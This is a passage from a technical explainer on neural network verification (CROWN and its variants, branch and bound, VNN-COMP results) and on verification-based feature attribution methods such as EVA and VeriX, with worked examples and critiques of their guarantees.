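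In a deeper network, CROWN also needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines. It gets them by running the same backward pass from each layer in turn, which takes roughly $m^2/2$ matrix products for $m$ layers, while IBP needs a couple of matrix-vector products per layer. Zhang and colleagues still ran CROWN on a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

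Computing these intermediate ranges with intervals and using CROWN only for the output saves time, but it can make the bounds much looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to do this in parts of their networks to divide the work between two GPUs. In MNIST networks with layers of 256 neurons, the lower bounds moved by up to 5.64 in the "256×4" model and by up to 792 in the "256×6" model. Bounds that loose are still sound, but they can't prove anything about a classifier.

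The method also works for activation functions other than ReLU. For a smooth function such as tanh or the sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use suitable tangents and chords as the two lines, and the backward pass stays the same. Later versions also cover the operations inside a transformer, though it is harder to keep the approximations tight there.

### Choosing better slopes

CROWN chooses the lower slope for each neuron separately, so its choice doesn't always give the best bound on the margin. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the chord. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's more flexible choice improved the certified radius by up to 26%. In the example network, though, Fast-Lin gives a tighter bound. The chord for neuron 1 has slope $7.5/9 = \tfrac{5}{6}$, and using this slope for the lower line gives a lower bound of −1.95 instead of −2.2.

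α-CROWN avoids having to pick a rule by treating every lower slope as a variable and adjusting them all by gradient ascent. With slope α for neuron 1, the example becomes

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; \big(2\alpha - \tfrac{5}{3}\big)x_1 + \alpha x_2 - 1.533.$$

If α is below 5/6, the coefficient of $x_1$ is negative, so the minimum is $4.5\alpha - 5.7$, at $x_1 = 2.5$ and $x_2 = -0.5$. If α is above 5/6, the minimum is $-1.5\alpha - 0.7$, at $x_1 = x_2 = -0.5$. The first expression rises with α and the second falls, so the best bound is −1.95, where they meet at α = 5/6.

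Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any point, and poor optimisation can weaken the bound but not produce a false proof. Each step takes about as much computation as another CROWN pass plus its gradient. The slopes also take up memory, since the verifier may store different ones for the same neuron when it bounds different quantities.

In the example, no choice of slope gives a bound tighter than −1.95. The remaining error comes from the chord over neuron 2, which has no adjustable parameters and lies above the true ReLU by as much as 5/6 (at $z_2 = 0$).

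### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes this error by treating the two halves of a ReLU separately. In the version De Palma and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases, which starts with only the whole problem. It searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it takes a case from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the case is resolved. If the bound is zero or negative, the verifier picks an uncertain neuron, splits the case into "$z \ge 0$" and "$z \le 0$", and adds both halves to the list. The verifier has proved robustness once the list is empty.

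In the example at ε = 1.5, splitting on neuron 2 is a good choice. This is the same as splitting on the sign of $x_1$, and it removes the chord from both cases.

- If $x_1 \ge 0$, then $h_2 = 2x_1$ exactly. The bound is $(2\alpha - 2)x_1 + \alpha x_2 - 0.7$, and α = 1 turns this into $x_2 - 0.7$, whose minimum is −1.2.
- If $x_1 \le 0$, then $h_2 = 0$. The bound is $\alpha(2x_1 + x_2) - 0.7$, and α = 0 gives −0.7.

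The bound for the whole problem is the lower of the two cases' bounds, −1.2, which is exact. Optimising the slopes again after the split avoids a looser bound. In the second case, $z_1$ runs from −1.5 to 2.5, so CROWN's usual rule would set α = 1 and the bound would return to −2.2.

A real verifier would have stopped before finding the exact minimum, since the input $(1, -0.5)$ is an easy counterexample with scores of 1.5 and 2.7. The exact minimum is still useful when a method requires the largest amount by which the prediction can fail.

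The choice of neuron matters just as much. Splitting on neuron 1 first gains nothing at all, and it also shows what β-CROWN adds. In the case $z_1 \ge 0$, we have $h_1 = z_1$ and the chord over neuron 2 remains, so the bound is again $\tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + x_2 - 1.533$. Its minimum over the full box is −2.2, at $x_1 = x_2 = -0.5$. But $z_1$ is −1.5 at that point, which this case excludes. β-CROWN uses the fact that, for any $\beta \ge 0$,

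$$g(x) \;\ge\; g(x) - \beta z_1(x) \qquad \text{wherever } z_1(x) \ge 0,$$

where $g$ is the linear bound. The right-hand side is another linear function, so its minimum over the box is just as easy to compute. With β = 1/6 the $x_1$ terms cancel and the bound rises from −2.2 to −1.95. In the opposite case one adds $\beta z_1$ instead, and β = 5/6 raises the bound from −5.7 to −1.95. So after this split the verifier has two cases to deal with and the same −1.95 that it had before splitting. Practical verifiers use heuristics to guess which split will help most.

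β-CROWN optimises the βs together with the slopes. The alternative is to solve a linear program for each case, which is slow and hard to run on a GPU. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, β-CROWN turns the work into batches of matrix multiplications, so that a GPU can bound thousands of cases at once. More recent versions add cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out combinations of neuron states which the search has already found to be impossible or safe.

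The margin also has an upper end, and some attribution scores make use of it. The same methods bound it, with the roles of the two lines reversed. For ε = 1.5 the results are:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Upper bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −5.7 | 6.8 |
| CROWN | −2.2 | 2.8 |
| Optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | −1.95 | 2.63 |
| One split on the sign of $x_1$, slopes optimised again | −1.2 | 2.11 |
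| True range | −1.2 | 1.8 |

The upper end needs a second split, on the sign of $z_1$, before it is exact.

Each split can double the number of cases, so the worst case is exponential. Splitting the input range instead of the ReLUs works well for networks with few inputs, as in aircraft control, but De Palma and colleagues prefer to split on ReLUs when the input is an image with hundreds or thousands of pixels. Since computing an attribution takes many similar queries, some methods reuse the tree of cases from one query in the next.

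### What verifiers can handle now

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, is the best public record of what these methods can verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools on 3,373 problems from 24 regular benchmarks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of these problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, though one of its answers was wrong. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, settled 3,108.

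The collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017 are now easy to verify. The first runs on that benchmark took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Image classifiers are harder to verify. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. This slightly understates what it can do, because the benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify. But at 100 seconds per problem, an attribution method that solves one for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could take almost 22 hours to produce a single explanation.

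The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But some of these properties perturb a single pixel, so most of the network's neurons can vary only a little. The number of uncertain neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters, and it depends on the perturbation set and on how the network was trained.

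Verification can be slow even for networks trained specifically for it. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a benchmark of such networks, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% ended without an answer, rising to 14% for one widened CIFAR-10 network.

Branching accounts for much of what the best tools can do. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without branching if these fail. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison is somewhat unfair because several benchmarks exclude problems that CROWN can solve by itself. SuperSimple came much closer on counterexamples, finding 1,007 to α,β-CROWN's 1,182.

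Verification of transformers is further behind. The competition's two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The designers also replaced the standard layer normalisation with a component that is easier to verify. At ε = 1/255 on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark excludes almost every image with a known counterexample, so it would rarely expose a false proof. ACT also lost points for wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so I would wait for independent confirmation before counting its result as progress on transformers.

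The eight highest-ranked tools all ran on a machine with a GPU. In attribution, many earlier methods relied on exact solvers that *FAME* describes as limited to CPUs and unable to scale to large networks. With GPUs, memory becomes the next limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory almost in half, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, by splitting a very wide layer across two GPUs. A second technique stores only part of the weights on each GPU and fetches the rest when needed. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and lowers peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights, so dividing up the weights has a limited effect.

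The largest language models have a trillion parameters or more, over ten million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Nobody can compute useful bounds through a whole model of that size, or even through much smaller language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with models of up to about two billion parameters and verify one layer at a time. They collect the layer's internal activations on altered versions of a sentence, enclose them in a continuous set, and bound how far a simpler, more interpretable network can differ from the layer over that set. The proof starts from those activations, so it doesn't cover every activation that the earlier layers could produce from the original set of altered sentences.

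*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to certify the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It reports that the predicted next word is stable for 40% of 50 test samples at a radius of 0.002. The method multiplies an estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen because a factor of 1.5 produced some false certificates. With a factor of 2, none appeared in 450 checks. This is good evidence that the 40% figure is about right, but it doesn't prove that the prediction is stable for any of those samples.

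## Scoring features with verified bounds

A verified bound covers many features varying together, but a heat map needs a separate score for each pixel or region. EVA, the method of Fel and colleagues, computes these scores by holding one region fixed at a time and measuring how much the worst-case bound improves. Each bound holds for every perturbation in the set, but the differences between bounds can still rank features in the wrong order.

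### Importance as closeness to a counterexample

The underlying notion of importance comes from Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. They treat features as important if small changes to them easily flip the prediction. For a set $S$ of features that an explanation marks as relevant, their measure Robustness-$S_r$ is the distance to the nearest counterexample when only those features may change:

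$$\varepsilon^*_S = \min \big\{ \lVert \delta \rVert_p : \text{the class at } x + \delta \text{ is not } c, \text{ and } \delta_j = 0 \text{ for } j \notin S \big\}.$$

A shorter distance to the nearest counterexample is better. In the example network, that distance is 0.3 if only $x_2$ may change and 1.15 if only $x_1$ may change, so an explanation that ranks $x_2$ first scores better. To grade a whole heat map, Hsieh and colleagues compute the distance when only the $K$ highest-scoring features may change, repeat this for a range of $K$, and take the area under the resulting curve.

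Computing this distance exactly is NP-hard. A successful attack gives an upper bound on it, and a verifier gives a lower bound. Hsieh and colleagues used only an attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), because the verifiers of the time were too slow and often gave much looser estimates. A high PGD estimate can therefore mean either that the chosen features don't matter much or that the attack missed a nearby counterexample.

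Hsieh and colleagues also designed an attribution method, Greedy-AS, to do well on these measures. It builds the relevant set in steps, each time drawing random subsets of the remaining features, because testing features one at a time would miss pairs that matter only in combination. For each subset, it uses PGD to estimate the distance to a counterexample. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this distance from which features are in the subset, and adds the features with the best coefficients. On MNIST, the area under the Robustness-$S_r$ curve was 82.8 for Greedy-AS, 91.1 for the best competitor and 193.8 for a random ranking. Greedy-AS has an advantage here because it optimises this measure. More surprisingly, plain gradients came close to the best competitor, with 91.7, while SHAP got 101.5. They suspect that gradients benefit from not needing a reference value for "absent"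 pixels.

### Adversarial overlap and the EVA score

Fel and colleagues keep the radius fixed and measure how badly the prediction can fail within it. The adversarial overlap is the largest amount by which a rival class can beat the predicted class:

$$\text{AO}(C) = \max_{x' \in C} \; \max_{i \neq c} \; \big( f_i(x') - f_c(x') \big),$$

where $C$ is the perturbation set. This is the smallest margin with its sign reversed. A positive overlap means that a counterexample exists, and a larger one means that the network can prefer the wrong class by a wider gap. The example network has an overlap of 0.2 at ε = 0.5.

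An attack can only find a lower bound on the overlap, since a better counterexample may exist elsewhere. EVA instead uses an upper bound from a verifier. If $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ are verified lower and upper bounds on the score of class $i$, then

$$\text{AO}(C) \;\le\; \overline{\text{AO}}(C) = \max_{i \neq c} u_i - \ell_c.$$

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the prediction cannot change to another class anywhere in $C$. Now let $C_u$ be the part of the perturbation set in which the features in a group $u$ keep their original values. The score of that group is

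$$\text{EVA}(u) = \overline{\text{AO}}(C) - \overline{\text{AO}}(C_u).$$

A group scores high if freezing it prevents the rival class from getting ahead or greatly reduces its lead. All groups share the first pass, in which every feature can vary, so a grid of 144 cells takes 145 passes. A GPU can run many of these passes at once.

The first pass adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. EVA ranks the regions by $\overline{\text{AO}}(C_u)$ alone, lowest first.

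A feature can flip the prediction even if its exact score is zero. At ε = 1.5, the example network has an overlap of 1.2, which occurs when $x_2$ is lowered to −0.5. Freezing $x_1$ doesn't remove this counterexample, so $x_1$ scores zero. But changing $x_1$ alone can also flip the prediction, since the class scores at $(-0.5, 1)$ are 0 and 0.7. EVA misses this because changing $x_2$ alone produces a larger overlap. If two features can each produce the maximum overlap alone, both score zero.

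The method can also explain why the network didn't predict a particular class. For this, Fel and colleagues keep only that class in the maximum. They also split the perturbation set into one half where pixels can only get brighter and another where they can only get darker, and take the difference between the two scores. For a "4" with "9" as the target, the map marks where to add a stroke and where to remove one. Neither half contains images where some pixels get brighter and others darker, so this version misses counterexamples that need both changes.

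### Sampling the early layers of large models

Fel and colleagues split ImageNet models in two because most of the verifiers they considered could not easily handle these networks. They draw random perturbations of the image, run them through the early layers, and record the smallest and largest value of each activation. The verifier then uses the resulting box of activations as its perturbation set and bounds the class scores through the remaining layers.

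This gives up the guarantee, as they acknowledge, because the sampled range of an activation lies inside its true range. The gap can be huge in high dimensions. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values. Suppose a neuron sums them, and each can move by up to ε. The sum's true range is ±150,528ε, but under uniform sampling its standard deviation is only 224ε. Even a million samples would rarely go beyond five standard deviations, which is less than 1% of the range.

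Treating the activations as independent causes an error in the other direction, because the box includes combinations that no perturbed image produces. The final number is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the overlap. The ImageNet experiments split VGG-16 at its penultimate layer, so the verifier covered only the last of the network's 16 layers.

### The experiments

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scoring the cells of a 12-by-12 grid. The MNIST network had five fully connected layers and over 98% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network was a small convolutional network with 75% accuracy. The radius was 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet.

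They used four measures. Deletion and insertion replace or restore pixels in order of their scores and measure how quickly the prediction changes, though both have known biases. Robustness-$S_r$ is the area described above. μFidelity replaces random groups of 20% of the features with random values. It is the correlation between the resulting drop in the class probability and the sum of each group's attribution scores, where 1 is perfect.

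| Method | MNIST μFidelity | MNIST time (s) | CIFAR-10 μFidelity | CIFAR-10 time (s) | ImageNet μFidelity | ImageNet time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA (sampled early layers on ImageNet) | 0.428 | 1.29 | 0.352 | 12.7 | 0.048 | 6,454 |
| EVA with sampling only | 0.378 | 14.4 | 0.397 | 186.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Greedy-AS | 0.110 | 335 | −0.003 | 4,618 | 0.023 | 180,056 |
| RISE | 0.133 | 2.26 | 0.157 | 20.5 | 0.154 | 1,215 |
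| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.04 | −0.021 | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.36 |

The times are for 500 explanations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet. Two of the methods need convolutional layers, which the MNIST network lacks, so only nine were compared on MNIST. Among these, EVA had the best deletion, insertion and μFidelity scores, and came second to Greedy-AS on Robustness-$S_r$ (0.069 against 0.061). On CIFAR-10, EVA again had the best deletion and μFidelity scores. Greedy-AS had the best Robustness-$S_r$ on all three datasets, which Fel and colleagues attribute to the measure and the method using the same attack.

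The ImageNet results are much weaker. EVA had the best insertion score, 0.289, but it took almost two hours, while Grad-CAM++, a gradient method for convolutional networks, scored 0.285 in 0.19 seconds. Fel and colleagues describe EVA as second on μFidelity, but by their own numbers it was third, behind RISE and Grad-CAM++. It came fifth on deletion, behind four gradient methods.

Readers should be cautious about all of these rankings, because a method's place evidently depends a lot on choices such as the network and the implementation. Hsieh and colleagues found that Greedy-AS had the best deletion and insertion scores on MNIST, while Fel and colleagues found that it had the worst of both. Both groups replaced missing pixels with random values, but one used a convolutional network and the other a fully connected one, and their implementations differed in detail.

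Fel and colleagues ran EVA on MNIST with four verifiers to test whether better bounds give better explanations. "Forward" here means propagating linear bounds from the input towards the output, and "backward" means CROWN.

| Verifier | Average overlap bound | μFidelity | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.58 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.588 |
| Forward | 2.66 | 0.209 | 0.150 | 0.580 |
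| Backward | 2.36 | 0.274 | 0.115 | 0.607 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.428 | 0.089 | 0.736 |

The true average overlap is the same in every row and can't exceed 1.55, so at least 3.03 of the interval method's 4.58 is error. Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds give better scores. This holds for the table as a whole, but forward bounds did slightly worse than intervals on every measure despite being much tighter. The results also come from only four verifiers on one network, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

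Even the best average is positive, so on average the verifier did not certify that the prediction holds across the perturbation set. The experiments therefore mostly compare bounds that don't settle whether the prediction holds. This isn't a flaw in itself, because an attribution needs a perturbation set large enough that the prediction could change.

Fel and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with uniform random sampling, which gives a lower bound on each overlap instead of an upper one. On MNIST, sampling did worse than verification on three of the four measures. On CIFAR-10, it did better on μFidelity (0.397 against 0.352) and Robustness-$S_r$ (0.022 against 0.025), but worse on deletion and insertion. Whether verification improved fidelity therefore depended on the dataset and the measure, but sampling took 11 to 15 times as long.

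### When a difference of bounds misleads

None of these measures shows whether a score is close to the true drop in overlap, but the example network is small enough to check this by hand. At ε = 0.5 both neurons stay active, so the margin is $x_2 - 0.7$ and does not depend on $x_1$.

| Frozen feature | True overlap | Bound from separate class scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| $x_1$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
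| $x_2$ | −0.3 | 1.7 |

The true scores of $(x_1, x_2)$ are $(0, 0.5)$, but EVA's formula gives $(2.0, 0.5)$. The formula ranks $x_1$, which has no effect, above $x_2$, the only feature that has one, even though all three bounds are correct.

To see why, write each bound as the true overlap plus an error $e$, which is never negative. The score becomes

$$\text{EVA}(u) = \underbrace{\text{AO}(C) - \text{AO}(C_u)}_{\text{true drop}} + e(C) - e(C_u).$$

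For $x_2$, both errors are 2.0, so they cancel. Freezing $x_1$ removes the entire error, and this reduction adds to its importance score. A feature can therefore get a high score merely because it makes the network harder to bound.

The bounds on the separate class scores are already exact, so a better verifier would help only if it bounded the margin directly. If CROWN does this, all three overlaps are exact and the scores are $(0, 0.5)$. In larger networks the margin bounds will also be loose, so bounding the margin directly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

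Boetius and colleagues avoid this problem for Shapley values by running bound propagation on the change a feature causes in the output. This is harder for EVA because its two overlaps can occur at different inputs.

### Intervals instead of single scores

Attacks and verifiers bound the overlap from opposite sides, so together they can give an interval that is certain to contain the true drop. Let $A(C)$ be the largest overlap that an attack has found in $C$, and let $V(C)$ be the verified upper bound. Then

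$$\max\big(0,\; A(C) - V(C_u)\big) \;\le\; \text{AO}(C) - \text{AO}(C_u) \;\le\; V(C) - A(C_u).$$

The zero is there because freezing features can never increase the true overlap. The attack doesn't have to succeed, because any input in the set, including the original image, gives a valid lower bound. A weak attack only makes the interval wider. The sampling-only version of EVA already computes lower bounds, so combining it with the verified version would be enough to produce such intervals.

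At ε = 0.5, a good attack finds overlaps of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3 in the three cases above. With the loose bounds from separate class scores, the intervals are $[0, 2.0]$ for $x_1$ and $[0, 2.5]$ for $x_2$. These intervals overlap, so they certify no ranking, which is much better than the definite but wrong ranking from before. With CROWN on the margin, the intervals shrink to single points, 0 and 0.5, which proves that $x_2$ has the higher score.

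Bassan and colleagues use a similar idea for neural additive models. They measure a feature's importance by how far it can push the output towards the decision boundary. In an additive model, this equals the drop in overlap from freezing the feature, provided each feature varies independently. For each feature, a verifier repeatedly checks whether the output of its small network can fall below the midpoint of the current interval, and each check halves the interval. The search stops when all the intervals are disjoint, which proves the ranking. If two features are equally important, their intervals never separate, so a practical version needs a limit on precision.

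Users often don't need every feature's interval to be separate from the others. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, compute intervals that show how Shapley values could change if a few extra training records reached the leaves of a decision tree. For one patient whom the tree classified as non-diabetic, the intervals for the size of each contribution were $[0.133, 0.141]$ for plasma glucose, $[0.122, 0.135]$ for body mass index and $[0.053, 0.073]$ for age. The intervals for glucose and body mass index overlap, so Zhu and colleagues call the two features incomparable, but both are certain to rank above age, and a user can still rely on them as the top two.

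Ladner and Althoff give a simple rule for finding such groups. A feature is certain to be among the top $K$ if fewer than $K$ other features have upper bounds at or above its lower bound. They apply the rule to the internal features of language models, but it works for any set of intervals.

Separate intervals can also hide a ranking that the same bounds would prove. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the endpoints for two features may come from different situations, so it's better to bound the difference between their scores directly. For EVA this is very easy, because the first pass cancels:

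$$\text{score}(i) - \text{score}(j) = \text{AO}(C_j) - \text{AO}(C_i).$$

Feature $i$ therefore ranks above feature $j$ whenever $A(C_j) > V(C_i)$. In the example network at ε = 1.5, with nothing frozen, an attack finds the true overlap of 1.2 and CROWN gives an upper bound of 2.2. With either feature frozen, CROWN happens to be exact, at 1.2 for $x_1$ and 0.7 for $x_2$. The score intervals, $[0, 1.0]$ for $x_1$ and $[0.5, 1.5]$ for $x_2$, intersect only because CROWN's bound is loose when nothing is frozen. The unfrozen overlap cancels when the scores are subtracted, leaving a difference of exactly $1.2 - 0.7 = 0.5$, so $x_2$ certainly ranks higher.

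Intervals bound only the score as it is defined. They can prove that $x_1$ scores lower than $x_2$ at ε = 1.5, but not that $x_1$ is safe to ignore.

### Two theorems about EVA

Fel and colleagues prove that EVA's ranking achieves the best possible Robustness-$S_r$ once enough features may vary (Theorem C.6). The proof assumes that the input has a unique nearest counterexample and sets ε to its distance, so that the perturbation set contains no other counterexample. A feature is essential if this counterexample changes it. Freezing an essential feature excludes the counterexample and lowers the overlap, which gives the feature a positive score, while any other feature scores zero because freezing it leaves the counterexample in the set. The essential features therefore rank first. Once all of them may vary, a perturbation can reach the nearest counterexample, so no other choice of features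 can do better.

This argument uses the exact overlap, whereas EVA computes upper bounds. In the example network, the nearest counterexample is at distance 0.3, and at ε = 0.3 changing $x_2$ alone is enough to reach a counterexample. But EVA's formula with separate class bounds gives $x_1$ a score of 1.2 and $x_2$ a score of 0.3, so the theorem's conclusion fails for the scores EVA computes.

The nearest counterexample in this example also isn't unique, because $x_1$ can take any value within 0.3 of the original. This is typical of the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which Fel and colleagues used in their experiments. Suppose the nearest counterexample leaves feature $i$ unchanged. Under $\ell_\infty$, that feature can still move slightly in either direction without leaving the perturbation set. If the margin is locally linear in the feature, one direction doesn't raise the margin, and moving that way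 gives another counterexample at the same distance. Such a counterexample can be unique only if the network has a kink exactly at the feature's original value.

So under $\ell_\infty$, barring such coincidences, a unique nearest counterexample must change every feature. (Clipping pixels to the valid brightness range would create exceptions for pixels that are already black or white.) The theorem then covers only the case where all features may vary, and every ranking does equally well in that case. The theorem is more informative under the $\ell_1$ norm, where the nearest counterexample often changes only a few features.

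The experiments don't meet the condition on the radius either, since they use ε = 0.5 for every MNIST image. Fel and colleagues suggest finding each image's own distance by binary search with a verifier. An incomplete verifier would find only a lower bound on that distance, so this step needs a complete one.

Theorem D.1 concerns stability. If the network is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input, and the input moves by at most $r$, then the explanation changes by at most

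$$4L(\varepsilon + r).$$

*Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis (Fel, 2025), repeats this bound in the main text. The bound can't be tight for small movements, because at $r = 0$ the input hasn't moved, so the explanation can't change, yet the bound is still $4L\varepsilon$.

For the exact overlap, a short argument removes ε. Fix the class $c$ and let $m(x)$ be the largest value of $f_i(x) - f_c(x)$ over the rivals. Each class score changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, so $m$ changes by at most $2L$ times that distance. If $z$ lies within $r$ of $x$, then applying the same perturbation δ to both gives

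$$|m(z + \delta) - m(x + \delta)| \le 2Lr.$$

This holds for every δ, so the maximum over δ also changes by at most $2Lr$. A score is the difference between two such maxima, one with all features free and one with $u$ frozen. Each score therefore changes by at most $4Lr$, which vanishes at $r = 0$. The published proof also includes the length of δ, which is unnecessary when one compares the same δ at both inputs.

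The bound of $4Lr$ applies to one score at a time. For a map of 144 cells, the $\ell_2$ distance between two maps could be up to $\sqrt{144} = 12$ times as large, or $48Lr$. Both inputs must also be scored for the same class $c$, so the bound doesn't cover a change of prediction between them.

Neither version automatically extends to verified bounds, which can jump even when the true overlap barely changes. Suppose the predicted class's score is $\text{ReLU}(z)$ and perturbations can move $z$ by 1 in either direction. If $z$ starts just above zero, CROWN's usual rule sets the lower slope to 1, which gives a lower bound of about −1. If $z$ starts just below zero, the slope and the bound are both 0, so a tiny change in the input can move the overlap bound by about 1.

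### What EVA does prove

*FAME* criticises hybrids of formal and statistical methods, including EVA, because they "often fail to preserve the mathematical properties of the explanation". Mélanie Ducoffe co-wrote both papers. The criticism clearly applies to EVA's ImageNet version, which samples the early layers. The fully verified version has no statistical step, but its scores aren't guaranteed either, because the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the true drop.

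Leaving ties aside, an individual pass proves that $u$ is a sufficient set if its bound $\overline{\text{AO}}(C_u)$ is zero or negative, because no perturbation that leaves $u$ unchanged can then make a rival class win. In the example network at ε = 0.5, CROWN on the margin gives −0.3 with $x_2$ frozen, which proves that $x_2$ alone is enough to guarantee the prediction. EVA computes this bound but reports only the difference. On a real image, freezing one cell out of 144 will seldom push the bound below zero, so finding a sufficient set usually means searching for a combination of many cells to freeze together.

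## Proving that a set of features fixes the prediction

A set of features is sufficient if the prediction can't change while those features keep their values and the others vary within the perturbation set. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the hard part is finding a small set. The usual method frees the features one at a time and calls a verifier at each step to check that the prediction still holds.

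### Minimal and minimum sets

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient. It is minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features.

Fixing an extra feature only removes inputs from the set to be checked, so every set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. This is why "minimal" is defined in terms of dropping single features. If a group of features could be dropped without losing sufficiency, so could any one feature in the group.

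A minimal set can be larger than the minimum. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives an example with three binary features. At the input (1, 1, 1), the first two features together fix the prediction and neither does so alone, so they form a minimal set. But the third feature fixes the prediction by itself, so the minimum size is one.

### Freeing one feature at a time

VeriX, the system of Wu and colleagues, finds a minimal set with a deletion algorithm, adapted from a 1991 method for finding conflicting constraints in linear programs. It works as follows:

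1. Put the features in some order. At the start, none of them is free.
2. Take the next feature and let it vary within the perturbation set, together with all the features freed so far. Hold everything else at its original value and run the verifier.
3. If the verifier proves that the prediction holds, leave the feature free. Otherwise keep it, and save the counterexample if the verifier found one.
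4. After the last feature, return the features that were kept.

The kept features are sufficient because the algorithm frees a feature only after the verifier proves that the prediction holds for the larger free set. At the start no feature can vary, so the prediction trivially holds. The last successful proof covers the final free set. This argument only requires the verifier to be sound.

Minimality also requires a complete verifier. If the algorithm kept feature $j$, a complete verifier must have found a counterexample that changes only $j$ and features that were already free. Those features are still free at the end, so the same counterexample shows that the final set would fail without $j$.

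These counterexamples take no extra work to find, and they show why each feature was kept. Restoring only feature $j$ to its original value in its counterexample returns the prediction to the original class, because the remaining changes are all to free features. For an MNIST "1", Wu and colleagues coloured the kept pixels by the class of their counterexamples, showing which pixels ruled out an "8", a "5" or a "2".

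The algorithm needs only two queries for the example network at ε = 0.5. The margin is $x_2 - 0.7$ throughout the perturbation set. Freeing $x_1$ leaves the margin at 0.3, so $x_1$ stays free. Freeing $x_2$ as well allows the input (1, 0.5), where the class scores are 2.5 and 2.7. A complete verifier finds a counterexample of this kind, so the algorithm keeps $x_2$ fixed and returns $\{x_2\}$. Testing the features in the opposite order gives the same answer.

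### What loose bounds do to a set

Interval bounds on the separate class scores give a different result. With only $x_1$ free, the first score lies in $[2, 4]$ and the second in $[1.7, 3.7]$, so the lower bound on the margin is $2 - 3.7 = -1.7$. A negative lower bound does not prove that the prediction is fixed, so the algorithm keeps $x_1$. With only $x_2$ free, the bound is $-0.2$, so the algorithm keeps $x_2$ too. The returned set $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is sufficient, but it is uninformative because it is the whole input.

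The same intervals caused a worse error in the EVA scores, where they wrongly ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$. In the deletion algorithm, a loose bound can only stop the verifier from proving that a feature can be freed. The algorithm then keeps that feature, so the set may be larger than necessary, but the kept features still fix the prediction.

Here, "bigger" means bigger than necessary. An incomplete verifier can also lead the search to a different minimal set, which may even be smaller than the one found with a complete verifier. In Bassan and Katz's example, suppose the algorithm tests the third feature first. With a complete verifier, it frees that feature and ends up keeping the first two. If a weaker verifier failed on this first query, the algorithm would keep the third feature and could then free the other two.

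If a feature was kept without a counterexample, the verifier failed to decide whether it could be dropped. A user can list these features separately and run a stronger verifier on them later.

### Why the order matters

In an example with four pixels, the margin is 0.35. Within the perturbation set, one pixel can lower the margin by 0.3 and each of the other three by 0.1, and the effects add up. If the algorithm starts with the three weak pixels, it frees them all, since together they lower the margin by at most 0.3, and then it has to keep the strong one. If it starts with the strong pixel, it frees that one but keeps the other three, since freeing any of them would bring the total reduction to 0.4. Both results are minimal, but the first keeps one pixel and the second keeps three.

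When effects add up like this, going from weakest to strongest always gives a minimum set. In a neural network the effects interact, so this order is only a heuristic. VeriX estimates each pixel's strength by changing that pixel alone and recording how much the predicted class's score changes, which takes one run of the network per pixel. It sets the pixel to zero on traffic signs but inverts its brightness on MNIST, because most background pixels there are already zero.

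### The VeriX experiments

Wu and colleagues' 2023 results are for small networks. The MNIST classifier had two hidden layers of 10 neurons and 92% accuracy. The other classifier was a convolutional network with 94% accuracy on the ten most common classes of GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The radius was 5% on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB, and each query had a time limit of 300 seconds.

| Method | MNIST pixels | MNIST time (s) | GTSRB pixels | GTSRB time (s) |
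|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, sensitivity order | 180.6 | 175 | 357.0 | 854 |
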